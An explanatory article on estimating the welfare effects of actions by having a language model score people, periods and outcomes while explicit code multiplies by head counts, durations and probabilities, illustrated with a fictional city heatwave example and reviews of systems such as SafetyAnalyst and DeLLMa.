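# Estimating welfare in parts: a learned model scores, explicit code adds

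## What is being estimated, and why separate the scoring from the adding?

Some computer systems that judge how good or bad an action would be split the work between two components. A learned model, usually a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text), estimates how much better or worse off each person would be under each outcome and how likely each outcome is. Ordinary program code, which a person can read line by line, then multiplies the welfare estimates by the probabilities and adds the results. Adding up welfare is an idea from utilitarian philosophy that is more than two centuries old, but using a language model to estimate the numbers is recent.

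A city that expects a five-day heatwave might be able to afford only one of two plans. It could open cooling centres, which would give slight relief to 20,000 residents, or send nurses on daily visits to 1,000 frail people who live alone, each of whom would benefit a lot. Which plan would do more good?

The *baseline* is what would happen without the action, here a heatwave with neither plan in place. A *welfare score* is a number for how much better or worse off one person is in one period than under the baseline. Zero means no difference, and a negative score means that the action leaves the person worse off. Suppose that the periods are days, and that a model scores a day with a cooling centre nearby at +1 and a day with a nurse's visit at +30. (These figures are imaginary.)

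The *aggregation rule* is the formula in code that turns scores, numbers of people, durations and probabilities into a total. The simplest rule multiplies them. If forecasters put the chance of the heatwave at 0.8, and neither plan has any effect in cool weather, the total for the cooling centres is 20,000 × 1 × 5 × 0.8 = 80,000 and the total for the nurses is 1,000 × 30 × 5 × 0.8 = 120,000.

A total like this has three important properties. It has *scope sensitivity*, which means it changes in proportion to the number of people, so visits to 2,000 frail residents would come to 240,000. It has *duration sensitivity*, so ten equally hot days would also double it. It also has *probability sensitivity*, so the nurses' total drops to 60,000 with a forecast of 0.4.

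### Moral arithmetic, by hand and by program

The arithmetic goes back to the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789) he listed seven circumstances on which the value of a pleasure or pain depends. Intensity, duration, certainty and nearness in time belong to the sensation itself. Fecundity is the chance that more of the same kind follows, and purity the chance that the opposite kind does not. Extent is the number of people who feel it. His procedure is almost like a program: start with one person, add up the pleasures and the pains that the act would bring, take the balance, repeat for everyone whose interests are at stake, and sum the balances. Bentham meant this as a standard to keep in view, and did not expect anyone to work through it before every moral judgement or every vote in a legislature. He also noticed that intensity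 is hard to estimate. Someone who buys an estate considers how long, how surely and how soon they will have it, but not how intensely they will enjoy it, because that depends on what they come to do with it.

Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, describe JEREMY, a program that carries out a simplified version of this "moral arithmetic". The Andersons' Machine Ethics project page dates it to a 2004 workshop. The user names an action and each person it would affect. For each person, the user picks one of five levels, from very pleasurable to very displeasurable, and one of three likelihoods. The program converts the levels to 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2 and the likelihoods to 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. It multiplies the two numbers for each person, sums the products, and displays the action with the highest sum. A person who is "somewhat likely" to find the action very pleasurable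 adds 2 × 0.5 = 1 to the sum. A fuller version of the algorithm also multiplies by a duration, for instance in days.

The designers thought that an ideal program of this type might do better than a person because it would calculate the sum strictly instead of guessing, would not favour friends, and could consider every option. But they added that whoever follows the theory, human or machine, first needs information about each pleasure's intensity and duration. Anderson and Anderson (2011) repeat this condition in *Philosophical Concerns with Machine Ethics*.

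Meeting that proviso is most of the work. For the cooling centres alone, a user of JEREMY would have to fill in 20,000 entries, and the program gives no help in deciding what to enter. JEREMY's scale also affects the result, because it counts the best possible day as only twice as good as a somewhat pleasant one. A nurse's visit therefore gets a 2 and a cooling centre a 1. The totals are then 1,000 × 2 × 0.8 = 1,600 for the nurses and 20,000 × 1 × 0.8 = 16,000 for the centres, which is ten times as much. The earlier sum favoured the nurses, but the arithmetic is correct in both, and they disagree only because different numbers went in.

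Lander University's *The Hedonistic Calculus*, a teaching page on Bentham's method, calls quantifying pleasure the major problem. It suggests ratings from 0 to 10, like the scales clinicians use for pain. Its reading list also includes early work by Rafal Rzepka and Kenji Araki, who explored in 2013 whether sentiment analysis, software that classifies the emotional tone of text, could supply the values.

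A language model covers many more cases, because it will produce an estimate for any person and situation described in words. Given a description of an 84-year-old with heart failure in a flat without air conditioning, it can return a score for a day at 38°C with a nurse's visit, compared with the same day without the visit. The city doesn't need 20,000 separate entries, because similar people can share a score, which the code multiplies by a *head count*, the number of people in the group. A *cell* is a combination of person (or group), period and outcome that receives its own score. The scores may be wrong, and adding them exactly does not correct them.

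### One overall score instead

In *holistic scoring*, the model reads a description of a whole plan and returns one score or verdict, such as 71 out of 100 for the cooling centres and 78 for the nurses. This is simpler because it skips the arithmetic and takes only one request per plan. It also has the advantage of leaving room for considerations that don't fit in any cell, such as a promise the city made last year to people who live alone. Anderson and colleagues abandoned the pure sum as a complete theory of right action because it could permit killing one person to save five, and turned to a system that balances several duties. An estimate of welfare can still be one input to a decision without settling it.

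The 71 is flawed as an estimate of welfare, though, because nobody can tell what it depends on. If the centres served 2,000 people instead of 20,000, they would do about a tenth as much good, but the model might still return 69.

People sometimes behave this way when they give overall judgements. Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992), in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, asked shoppers at two malls in Georgia what they would pay for wire-net covers to protect migratory waterfowl. One group read that the covers would prevent 2,000 deaths, another 20,000, and another 200,000. Each group gave more than 280 usable replies. The mean answers were $80, $78 and $88, the median was $25 in all three groups, and the differences were not statistically significant. Psychologists call this scope neglect.

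Household budgets are limited, so a hundredfold increase to $8,000 was not a realistic expectation. But an offer that does not rise at all is hard to read as a measure of what the birds are worth. Exxon commissioned the study after the Exxon Valdez oil spill, when it could expect a damages claim based on surveys of this type, although the team maintains that Exxon did not influence the design. In *Contingent Valuation Surveys*, the economist Richard Carson draws attention to Exxon's sponsorship of such research and argues that insensitivity to scope is unlikely to be the rule in these surveys. Overall judgements can therefore neglect numbers, but how often they do so is disputed.

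Something similar happens with time. In 1996 the physician Donald Redelmeier and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman published recordings of the moment-to-moment pain of 154 patients during colonoscopy and 133 during lithotripsy, a treatment that breaks up kidney stones with shock waves. When patients were asked afterwards to judge the total pain, their answers followed the pain at the worst moment and during the last three minutes. *Memories of colonoscopy* (Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman, 2003) describes the general finding, known as duration neglect, that the length of an episode "has relatively little effect on subsequent evaluations". *Mental effort and discomfort* reports a similar result for a demanding mental task, where the real-time total did not predict the total that participants remembered.

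The effect seems to be strongest for intense episodes. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* (2026) cites research on ordinary days in three national samples, where the average of people's feelings, weighted by how long each lasted, best predicted how they rated the day. But even this weighted average stays the same when more equally pleasant days are added.

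What about language models? Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, presented models with pairs of outcomes and forced them to pick A or B, repeating each question and swapping the order. From the choices they inferred a utility for each outcome, a number that is higher the more reliably the model picks that outcome over others. Some of the outcomes were quantities of a good, such as a number of human lives in a particular country. For these the utilities often lay close to a logarithmic curve:

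U(N) = a ln N + b

N is the number of units, and a and b are constants that the researchers fitted separately for each good. Every tenfold increase in N adds the same amount, so going from 10 to 100 lives counts as much as going from 100 to 1,000.

A fitted logarithmic curve does not prove that the model is making an error such as scope neglect. A logarithm still rises with N, so a model with this curve ranks saving more lives above saving fewer. Its choices differ from those of a straight line only in gambles and in trades between different goods. An even chance of saving either 10 people or 1,000 has the same logarithmic utility as saving 100 for certain, while on a straight line it equals saving 505. Diminishing value is reasonable for some goods, and money is the usual example.

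The spacing between the fitted numbers also depends on how consistently the model chooses, and on the statistical assumptions used to convert that consistency into distance. If a model picks 20 over 10 almost every time but chooses less consistently between 1,010 and 1,000, the fit can place the large quantities close together even if the model would count them correctly when adding. Mazeika and colleagues also dropped the entities for which the logarithm fitted badly, so the remaining fits make the logarithm look more accurate than it was across all the entities. Their evidence on probability is encouraging, because larger models gave lotteries utilities closer to the probability-weighted average of the prizes.

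If a city took its totals from utilities that grow logarithmically with the number of people, the totals would not be proportional to that number. With explicit code, the city does not have to guess the shape of the curve, because the formula uses the actual number of people, such as 20,000.

### Why let a formula do the combining?

Moving the sum into code would achieve little if the judge were equally bad at scoring. The argument for the split rests on an old finding that people are much better at scoring than at combining the scores. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed studies that compared the predictions of trained clinicians with those of simple statistical formulas, and the formulas did better. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) showed that the formulas did not even have to be good ones to do better than human judges.

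One of Dawes's comparisons concerns 111 graduate students in psychology at the University of Oregon, whom the faculty rated in 1969. The admissions committee's earlier judgements correlated .19 with those ratings, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. A formula with statistically optimal weights for test scores, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's college correlated .38 on data not used to set the weights. With equal weights for all three, the correlation was .48. The committee's figure rests on only 23 of the students, because its rating scale had changed from year to year, so the exact size of the gap is unreliable. The direction is better supported, since equal weights predicted better than the average judge in all five comparisons that Dawes tabulates.

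The article's most telling evidence for why adding three numbers should beat a committee is a study by Hillel Einhorn, in which the same doctors both coded the features of each case and combined them into a judgment. They examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded a number of features, and then rated the overall severity of each case. The overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but the coded features did predict survival when a regression formula combined them. The formula had some advantage, since its weights came from the survival data. Dawes concludes that people "are bad at integrating information from diverse and incomparable sources", but good at picking the relevant variables and coding them.

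Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, makes the related point that crude formulas work because expertise has already gone into choosing their variables. One such formula predicts marital happiness by subtracting how often a couple fight from how often they make love. If those were replaced with irrelevant variables, such as the average monthly rainfall in Nigeria, no choice of weights would make the formula useful.

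In welfare estimation, the learned model takes the place of the doctor at the microscope, and the code takes the place of the regression. The analogy is imperfect because the judges in these studies were people, and a language model may have different strengths. The studies could also check predictions against grades, diagnoses and deaths, whereas nobody has a list of true welfare totals. Dawes did consider cases with no outcome to check against. In one, a dispute over police ammunition in Denver, Hammond and Adelman asked policymakers what a bullet should and should not do, asked ballistics experts to rate the bullets on each point, and added the ratings with equal weights. The city council accepted the bullet with the highest total. This is close to the division of labour in the heatwave example, though a council's acceptance is weaker evidence than a correlation with survival.

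A more serious difference is the size of the numbers. Equal weights did well in Oregon because the three variables were on a standard scale, which removes their units and evens out their spread. A welfare total keeps the differences in size, 20,000 people against 1,000 and a score of 30 against 1, so it can be sensitive to a single score. If the model had scored a nurse's visit at 15 instead of 30, the nurses' total would be 60,000, and the city would open the cooling centres.

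## How does such a system work, step by step?

In the heatwave example, changing one score changed which plan ranked first. Before a program can use such a score, someone has to specify the options, the possible outcomes of each, whom those outcomes would affect, and for how long.

From here on, the example uses smaller plans, again with fictional figures. Each welfare score now covers one day, on a fixed scale from −10 to +10. Plan A opens a cooling centre, which 2,000 people would use during a ten-day heatwave. Plan B provides home care to 50 frail people for 300 days, starting with the heatwave.

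### The seven steps

1. List the actions. The city has Plan A and Plan B. Doing neither is the baseline, so a plan with a negative total is worse than no plan.
2. List the outcomes that each action could have. Exactly one of them must come true, so they have to exclude each other and leave nothing out. Under Plan A, either the centre opens and people use it, or it makes no difference, for instance because its air conditioning fails. Under Plan B, either carers visit every day, or the city cannot recruit any and nobody gets a visit.
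3. List the groups that each action would affect, with a head count for each. Here these are the 2,000 visitors and the 50 people receiving care. A fuller list would include the carers, and relatives who no longer have to take time off work.
4. Divide time into periods. A single score has to fit every day in a period, so a period should not mix very different days. The example has one period of 10 days for Plan A and one of 300 days for Plan B.
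5. Obtain a probability for each outcome. The centre works with probability 0.9 and makes no difference with probability 0.1. For home care the figures are 0.8 and 0.2.
6. Obtain a welfare score for each cell. The program sends the model a description of the group, the period, the outcome and the baseline, and the model returns a number. A day with the cooling centre gets +1, a day with home care gets +3, and a day on which nothing changes gets 0.
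7. Let code compute the total for each action and rank the actions.

People can write the list themselves or have a language model draft it. *SafetyAnalyst* (Li, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses a chain of prompts to judge whether an AI model should comply with a request. The language model first lists everyone the answer might affect, then the actions that might harm or benefit each of them, and then the effects of each action, which it labels for likelihood, severity and immediacy. A separate weighted sum then combines the labels. The sum doesn't include the number of people in each group, so a group of ten gets the same weight as a group of ten thousand unless the severity label happens to reflect the difference.

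### The formula

Step 7 uses this aggregation rule:

```
W(a) = Σ_o p(o|a) × Σ_g,t [ n_g × d_t × w(g,t,o) ]
```

- W(a) is the total for action a.
- Σ means "add up". The outer sum runs over the outcomes o, and the inner one over every combination of group g and period t.
- p(o|a) is the probability of outcome o if the city takes action a.
- n_g is the head count of group g.
- d_t is the length of period t, in days.
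- w(g,t,o) is the welfare score per day for one member of group g in period t under outcome o.

The action does not appear in w, so the outcome description must include whatever the action changes. An outcome could be "carers visit every day", but "the summer is hot" is not enough because it leaves open whether anyone gets care. The head count also stays the same across outcomes, so if 500 people would come to the centre on any hot day and another 1,500 only if the buses run, the city needs two groups. The second group scores 0 in the outcome without buses.

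The example has four cells:

| Plan | Outcome | Probability | People | Days | Score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Centre opens and people use it | 0.9 | 2,000 | 10 | +1 | 18,000 |
| A | Centre makes no difference | 0.1 | 2,000 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| B | Carers visit every day | 0.8 | 50 | 300 | +3 | 36,000 |
| B | No carers, no visits | 0.2 | 50 | 300 | 0 | 0 |

Plan A's total is 18,000 and Plan B's is 36,000, so the code ranks home care first. Most of its lead comes from the days after the heatwave. Home care contributes only 50 × 3 × 10 × 0.8 = 1,200 over the ten hot days, and 34,800 over the other 290. These totals are therefore the wrong measure for a city that cares only about getting people through the heat. The baseline also matters because the later days contribute so much. If relatives would have taken over the care after two months anyway, the days after that deserve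 a much lower score than +3.

Each unit in these totals is one point for one person for one day. Wellbeing researchers already use a similar unit, the WELLBY. Happier Lives Institute's *The WELLBY* defines it as one extra point on a 0 to 10 wellbeing scale for one person for one year. If a point on the city's scale were worth the same as a point on the WELLBY's scale, Plan A would produce about 49 WELLBYs and Plan B about 99.

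The ranking also assumes that the plans cost the same. *Cost-effectiveness and policy choice* gives the usual remedy: divide each policy's total by its net cost, then approve policies in order from the highest ratio down until the budget runs out. If home care cost three times as much as the centre, it would produce 12,000 points for the same money that produces 18,000 under Plan A.

### The program and its records

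In pseudocode, which is a program written for people to read, the procedure looks like this:

```
for each action a:
    outcomes = list_outcomes(a)
    groups   = list_groups(a)        # with head counts n
    periods  = list_periods(a)       # with lengths d
    p = get_probabilities(a, outcomes)
    stop if p does not sum to 1
    W[a] = 0
    for each outcome o, group g, period t:
        w = get_score(g, t, o, baseline)
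        save_record(a, o, g, t, p[o], n[g], d[t], w)
        W[a] = W[a] + p[o] * n[g] * d[t] * w
sort the actions by W, highest first
```

The functions whose names start with "list" or "get" may call a language model. Everything else is ordinary arithmetic. For each cell the program saves a record, which for home care might read:

```
action:        Plan B, home care
outcome:       carers visit every day
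probability:   0.8  (model, asked without the scores)
group:         frail residents who live alone
head count:    50   (city care register)
period:        days 1 to 300
baseline:      same people, same days, no visits
raw scores:    3, 3, 2, 4, 3
score used:    3    (mean)
reason:        help with washing, meals and medicines
model:         name, version, date, full prompt
contribution:  36,000
```

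Anyone who thinks the city can find only 30 clients can change that line and recompute the total without calling the model again. The line for the model version matters because a table with half its cells from one version and half from the next would not be on the same scale. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 language models mark student essays and compared five pairs of older and newer models. The average mark shifted in all five pairs, by up to 133 points on a scale of 1,000.

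The order in which the model gives its score and its reason can also matter. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, tested two small models that judged whether answers to medical and scientific questions met given criteria. Accuracy was highest in five of eight settings when the verdict came before the explanation. But a reason written after the score cannot have influenced it, so the reason is best read as a comment on the score and may not describe how the model reached it.

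### One score per group or per person

The formula works just as well with groups of one person. Scoring everyone separately captures differences between people, but it takes 50 requests instead of one for each outcome of Plan B, and the city needs a description of each client. With 20 groups, 12 periods and 10 outcomes, an action already has 2,400 cells.

Grouping clients does not distort the total if the score is the group's average. But a model given the description "a frail resident who lives alone" will probably score a typical resident, whose gain can be far from the average. Suppose that 45 of the 50 clients would gain 2 points a day and the other five, who cannot get out of bed unaided, would gain 10. The average gain is 2.8, for a total of 33,600, but using the typical score of 2 gives 24,000. Putting those five clients in their own group fixes this and adds one cell per outcome.

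### Scoring cells alone or together

The model can score each cell in a separate request (*isolated scoring*) or many cells in one request (*joint scoring*). This choice can change the scores a great deal.

Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked models to rate how it would feel to win or lose amounts between £0.20 and £12, on a scale from −50 to +50. They fitted curves in which the rating grows with the amount raised to some power. A power of 1 means the rating is proportional to the amount, and a power near 0 means the amount hardly affects the rating. When nine models rated each amount in isolation, the powers were between 0.01 and 0.37. When two of these models rated all the amounts in one request, the powers were 0.87 to 0.98. When these two were given their earlier ratings before each new one, the powers were 0.34 to 0.56.

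This compression could reverse the city's decision. Suppose a day of home care does three times as much good as a day with the cooling centre, but scoring each in isolation raises that ratio to the power of 0.2, which shrinks it to about 1.25. If the centre still scores +1, Plan B's total falls to about 15,000, and Plan A has the higher total.

The joint ratings may not be the right ones, though. Winning £12 may well not feel sixty times as good as winning £0.20. A model given all the amounts together might also copy their proportions into its ratings, and the description of a day with home care contains no such number to copy. The description should also leave out the number of people, because a model given "2,000 people" might raise the score, and the code would then multiply that higher score by 2,000.

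Joint scoring is cheaper, but Zhang and colleagues found that judging many criteria in one request generally lowered the quality of the judgements, mostly with the smaller model, and that a criterion's position in the list affected the verdict. When one request asks for several marks for the same essay, a good overall impression can also raise all of them, which psychologists call a halo effect. In Sunkavalli's test, separate requests halved this effect. A reasonable compromise is to score together only the cells that the city will trade off against each other, such as a day at the centre and a day of home care, and to repeat the request with the cells in a different order.

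A model can also rank cells, so it doesn't have to put a number on each one. *DeLLMa* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2024), a method for making decisions with language models, has the model rank small batches of outcomes and then fits a utility to each outcome from the rankings. But utilities fitted this way have no natural zero, so someone has to choose one before a program can multiply the utilities by head counts.

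### What the points on the scale mean

The code treats ten people at +1 as equal to one person at +10, so the scale has to make that trade fair. A range of "from −10 to +10" doesn't define what the scores mean, so the request should also include anchors, which are descriptions of particular scores. For example, +1 might be a few hours of relief from uncomfortable heat, and +10 the difference between a day in severe pain and a good ordinary day. Whoever writes these anchors is making a moral judgement about how many hours of relief outweigh a day of pain, and the resulting totals depend on that judgement.

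Models use a scale differently even when given the same written rubric. The 12 models in Sunkavalli's study agreed with human markers about equally well on which essays were better, with correlations between .47 and .56. But the average marks of the harshest and most lenient models were 219 points apart out of 1,000. Comparing a model's marks with human marks on between 30 and 100 essays was enough to correct most of the error that this kind of correction can remove. A city could do something similar by asking people who have received home care to rate their days with and without it. Asking the same model to score again would not replace these human ratings, because repeated scoring in the study made a model's marks more stable but not more accurate.

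*On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) describes a cheaper kind of anchor. Every request includes a reference example from the same category, which the model itself has already scored. This can make the scores consistent with each other, but it cannot correct them if they are all too high.

The range of the scale also matters. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had six models and twelve graduate students rate the same 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The models agreed with the students most on the 0–5 scale and least on the 0–10 scale, although the best scale varied with the task. None of the scales included negative numbers, so the study does not show whether −10 to +10 is a good choice. It does suggest that a city should not switch scales halfway and simply rescale the old scores.

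### What zero means

Scores that should be 0 need particular care because the code multiplies any error in them by the head count. Suppose the city adds the 200,000 residents who never use the cooling centre as another group, and the model gives them +0.1 instead of 0. They add 200,000 × 0.1 × 10 × 0.9 = 180,000 to Plan A, ten times the benefit to the people who use the centre. For groups that an action does not affect, it is safer to set the score to 0 by rule than to ask the model.

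As long as a person is alive both with and without the plan, the score is the difference between two levels of wellbeing. If home care raises someone from 4 to 7 on a scale from 0 to 10, the gain is 3, no matter which level counts as neutral. But if a carer's visit saves someone's life during a heatwave, that person's later days are compared with death, so the score depends on the *neutral point*, the level at which wellbeing is neither positive nor negative.

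Nobody knows where the neutral point is. *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes* (Dupret and Plant, 2026) collects eight survey estimates, ranging from 0.56 to 6.05 on a scale from 0 to 10. Much of the spread comes from how the questions are worded. In a British pilot survey, people put the point where life is no longer worth living at 1.26, but the point between satisfied and dissatisfied at 5.30. With a neutral point of 5, thirty more years at level 7 are worth (7 − 5) × 30 = 60 WELLBYs, and with a neutral point of 2 they are worth 150. Dupret and Plant recommend showing how the result changes with different neutral points, which is easy when the code sets the value on a separate line.

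### Listing outcomes or drawing them at random

Listing every outcome is easy when each plan has only two. The list grows quickly when an outcome combines several unknowns, such as how hot it gets and how many carers fall ill. Ten unknowns with four possible values each give 4^10 outcomes, more than a million.

Liu and colleagues get around this by sampling. The model labels each value of each unknown on a scale from "very likely" to "very unlikely", and code converts the labels into probabilities and randomly draws a value for each unknown. The expected total is the average over the draws. All actions are evaluated on the same draws, so a chance run of mild weather does not favour one of them. The method treats the unknowns as independent, which keeps it simple but would be wrong for heat and power cuts.

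Random draws also add noise. With 64 draws per action, one of the settings in *DeLLMa*, Plan B's total would have a standard error of 2,250, which is small next to its lead of 18,000. Rare outcomes are a bigger problem, because an outcome with a probability of 0.01 would be missing from the 64 draws more than half the time. A city that worries about an unlikely disaster should list it explicitly.

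Whichever method the city chooses, it should ask for probabilities without mentioning the stakes. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) gave six small models evidence about a case, such as a student's record, and asked how likely an event was, such as the student dropping out. They then presented the same evidence together with the costs of a wrong decision. Those costs have no bearing on how likely the event is, but when the models answered directly, their probabilities moved by roughly 0.16 to 0.24 beyond random variation. A shift of 0.2 would move Plan B from 36,000 to either 27,000 or 45,000. The leading models are far larger than any of these and may do better, but asking for the probabilities separately takes little extra work.

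### Where the head counts come from

Since each group's contribution is proportional to its head count, the city should take head counts from data wherever it can. For home care, it can use its own register. Visitor numbers for a centre that does not exist yet are harder to find, and last summer's attendance at libraries and pools may be the best guide. A language model can guess the missing numbers, but readers expect head counts to be facts, so the record should give the source of each one.

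The count also has to include only the people the score applies to. If 20,000 people live within walking distance of the centre but only 2,000 would come, the +1 applies to the 2,000. Entering 20,000 would raise Plan A's total to 180,000 without any change in what the centre does.

### Discounting later periods

The formula above counts a good day next year as much as a good day tomorrow. Discounting gives later welfare less weight by multiplying each term of the sum by a factor. In *Cost-effectiveness and policy choice*, the factor is (1 − δ)^t, where δ is the yearly discount rate and t is the number of years.

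Governments routinely discount future costs and benefits. Under HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting*, British officials multiply each year's costs and benefits by a factor from a table. In 2026 the government lowered its headline rate from 3.5% to 3%, following a review by the University of York (2026). At a constant 3.5%, a benefit 30 years away counts for about 36% as much as the same benefit today, and at 3%, about 41%. Plan B ends within a year, so a 3% rate takes off little more than 1%.

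Discount rates designed for money may not suit welfare scores. They partly reflect the expectation that people will be richer later and get less out of each extra pound, but a welfare score already measures what a person gets out of something. Discounting can also count a risk twice. In Dupret and Plant's formula, the rate represents deep uncertainty about the future. If the city's 0.8 already includes the chance that the care scheme collapses, discounting for that risk lowers the total again.

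### Keeping the arithmetic in code

A language model could also do the multiplication in its own text. The main reason to use code instead is that it returns the same total from the same cells every time, and anyone can check it. Code can also be more accurate. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked models released by 2025 to add two numbers of up to 100 digits. All the models that answered in text became less accurate as the numbers grew longer. A version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code did much better, and its remaining mistakes came from not using the code or from copying the result wrongly. Welfare totals have far fewer digits, so accuracy is only a modest reason to use code.

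The ranking belongs in code for a similar reason. In the study by Yamin and colleagues, between a quarter and a half of the untrained models' direct decisions contradicted the probability the model had just stated. Reasoning step by step reduced this to 5–8% for three of the larger models, but a sorting function never makes this mistake.

A model could write a new aggregation program for every decision, which would be more flexible, but a wrong program often runs without raising an error. *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2026) examines four models that solved problems by writing code. Between 56% and 82% of their failures were wrong answers, and the rest were syntax errors, crashes and timeouts. A fixed aggregation rule, which people have read and tested, avoids this risk. The heatwave cells can serve as one of the tests, since a correct version of the code will always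 return 18,000 and 36,000 for them.

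## Which systems have been built this way, and do they beat a single overall judgement?

The systems closest to this design each contain only some of its parts, and none scores every group of people in every period. SafetyAnalyst, a moderation system, gives the fullest list of who gains and who loses, but its sum leaves out head counts. DeLLMa uses probabilities much as the city's formula does, but considers a single decision-maker, such as a farmer choosing a crop. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026) rates how many people a harm affects, but its code adds this rating to the harm's severity instead of multiplying the two. The Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers presented in 2024, predicts how each participant in a discussion would rank some statements and treats the predictions as votes.

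| System | What the model estimates | Number of people | Length of time | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyAnalyst | Effects on each kind of person, with a severity label | Not used | Only "immediate" or "later" | One of three labels |
| DeLLMa | Which scenarios are better for the user | One user | Not separate | Weights each scenario |
| Policy simulation | Severity and reach of a harm in a short story | Added, on a scale of 1 to 5 | Not used | Only a cut-off |
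| Habermas Machine | Each participant's ranking of statements | One vote each | Not used | Not used |

### SafetyAnalyst: a sum over harms and benefits

To judge whether a chatbot should comply with a request, SafetyAnalyst arranges the people, actions and effects that it lists as a tree. For the request "Can you explain how phishing scams work?", one branch runs from people at risk of phishing, through fraud, to social harm. Another runs from businesses that improve their security training to better access to accurate information. Code then adds up all the effects:

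```
H = Σ_s,a,e  γ × W_action × W_likelihood × W_extent × W_immediacy
```

H is the harmfulness of complying, and the sum runs over every effect e of every action a on every stakeholder s. The four Ws are weights between 0 and 1 for the kind of action and for the likelihood, severity and immediacy of the effect. The factor γ discounts benefits and later effects. Benefits count as negative harm, and a request is classed as unsafe if H is above zero. In the phishing example, the largest harm contributes 0.21 and each of the three largest benefits contributes −0.13. H for the whole tree is −0.05, so the request is narrowly classed as safe.

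The formula has 28 adjustable weights, 16 of them for different kinds of harmful action. Li and colleagues chose the values that best reproduced the labels of 500 requests, half of them harmful. Anyone can read the weights, but they are far from what an estimate of welfare would need. The model labels each effect's likelihood as low (under 30%), medium (30 to 70%) or high (over 70%), and the fitted weight for "low" is close to zero. A 1% chance of a death and a 29% chance therefore get the same label, and neither has much effect on the sum. Three of the four severity levels for harms have equal weights, and the mildest has almost none. A benefit counts for 7.6% as much as a comparable harm.

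These weights may be sensible for a filter that has to reproduce somebody's labels. But the formula would not suit the city, because it ignores head counts and would treat a 10-day plan the same as a 300-day one.

Li and colleagues tested SafetyAnalyst as a filter on about 17,000 requests from public benchmarks. They report F1, a score out of 100 that is high only if a system catches most of the harmful requests and is usually right about the ones it flags. SafetyAnalyst averaged 81.2. WildGuard, a model of similar size that gives its verdict directly, averaged 71.7, and GPT-4, also asked for a direct verdict, averaged 81.6.

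The lead over WildGuard is less impressive than it looks. Nearly all of it comes from SORRY-Bench, which supplies more than half of the requests, including some in Tamil, Marathi and Malayalam, where WildGuard did badly. Only WildGuardTest mixes safe requests with unsafe ones; on the other benchmarks, a filter that blocked everything would get a perfect score. On WildGuardTest, WildGuard was slightly ahead for plainly worded requests (91.7 against 90.9) and further ahead for disguised ones (85.5 against 79.6), although it had some advantage because the same team built both the filter and the test.

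GPT-4 beat SafetyAnalyst on five of the six test sets. The exception was AIR-Bench, which uses the same catalogue of risks that SafetyAnalyst draws its categories of harmful action from. But GPT-4 is far larger than the two models that write SafetyAnalyst's trees. Those models have 8 billion parameters each and learned from trees that larger models produced. So neither comparison isolates the effect of the sum, which would require one model to judge the same requests both ways. Still, the results suggest that a sum over a small model's estimates can perform almost as well as a large model's direct judgement.

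Li and colleagues also shuffled one kind of label at a time to find out which ones the result depended on. On the plainly worded WildGuardTest requests, F1 fell from 90.9 to 82.0 with shuffled likelihoods, but only to 90.7 with shuffled severities. On another set of requests, shuffling severities raised F1 slightly. The nearly equal weights make this unsurprising, but severity is the label most like a welfare score, and it contributed nothing measurable here. SafetyAnalyst's accuracy is therefore poor evidence that language models can judge how bad an effect would be.

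The SafetyAnalyst team asked 126 online workers to check the entries in its trees, and the ratings were mixed. Leaving out those who were unsure, about 77% of the ratings were positive for stakeholders, 73% for the likelihoods of harms and 70% for their severities, but only 54% for harmful effects and 56% for beneficial ones. A yes-or-no verdict can still be right despite many doubtful entries if they don't all push it in the same direction. A welfare total is more sensitive to them because its size matters as well as its sign.

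The tree can also lack the most important branch. SafetyAnalyst listed no physical harm to infants when it analyzed a request for a post persuading parents to give honey to babies under a year old.

This detail makes SafetyAnalyst slower than WildGuard. It takes about 6 seconds per request, compared with 0.2, using small models that write each tree in two queries. Building a single tree with GPT-4o took 2,981 queries and cost $3.20. The time and cost would matter to a chatbot company with millions of messages a day, but not to a city with two plans.

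### DeLLMa: expected utility in code

Liu and colleagues tested the probability part of the design, though with money instead of welfare. A farmer, say, wants to know whether to plant apples or avocados. The language model forecasts unknowns such as the weather and demand, and ranks combinations of a crop and a scenario. Code converts the rankings into utilities with the Bradley–Terry method, which chooses numbers so that the gap between two items predicts how often one beats the other. Finally, code computes the expected utility of each crop:

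```
U(a) = Σ_θ  p(θ) × U(θ,a)
```

Here θ is a scenario, p(θ) its probability, and U(θ,a) the utility of action a in that scenario. This is the city's formula with one person and one period.

The farming test used seven fruits and a government market report from September 2021. The right answer was the fruit whose price times yield was highest the following year. Each combination of two or more fruits made one problem, 120 in total. The other test did the same with seven stocks, and the right answer was the stock with the highest return in December 2023.

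At its best settings, DeLLMa with GPT-4 chose the right fruit in 73.3% of the problems and the right stock in 64.2%. When Liu and colleagues put the same problems directly to o1-preview, a reasoning model from 2024, it chose the right fruit in 33.3% and the right stock in 35.0%. That is hardly better than random guessing, which would get about 30%, and each decision cost about as much as with DeLLMa.

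A comparison with GPT-4 alone is more relevant to the city. Like DeLLMa, GPT-4 listed the unknowns and estimated how likely they were, but it then made the decision itself, in text. DeLLMa did better than this too, but it used about ten times as much text, so some of the gain could come from the extra computation. A simpler version of DeLLMa that used much less text still beat the direct methods clearly on fruit, but only slightly on stocks.

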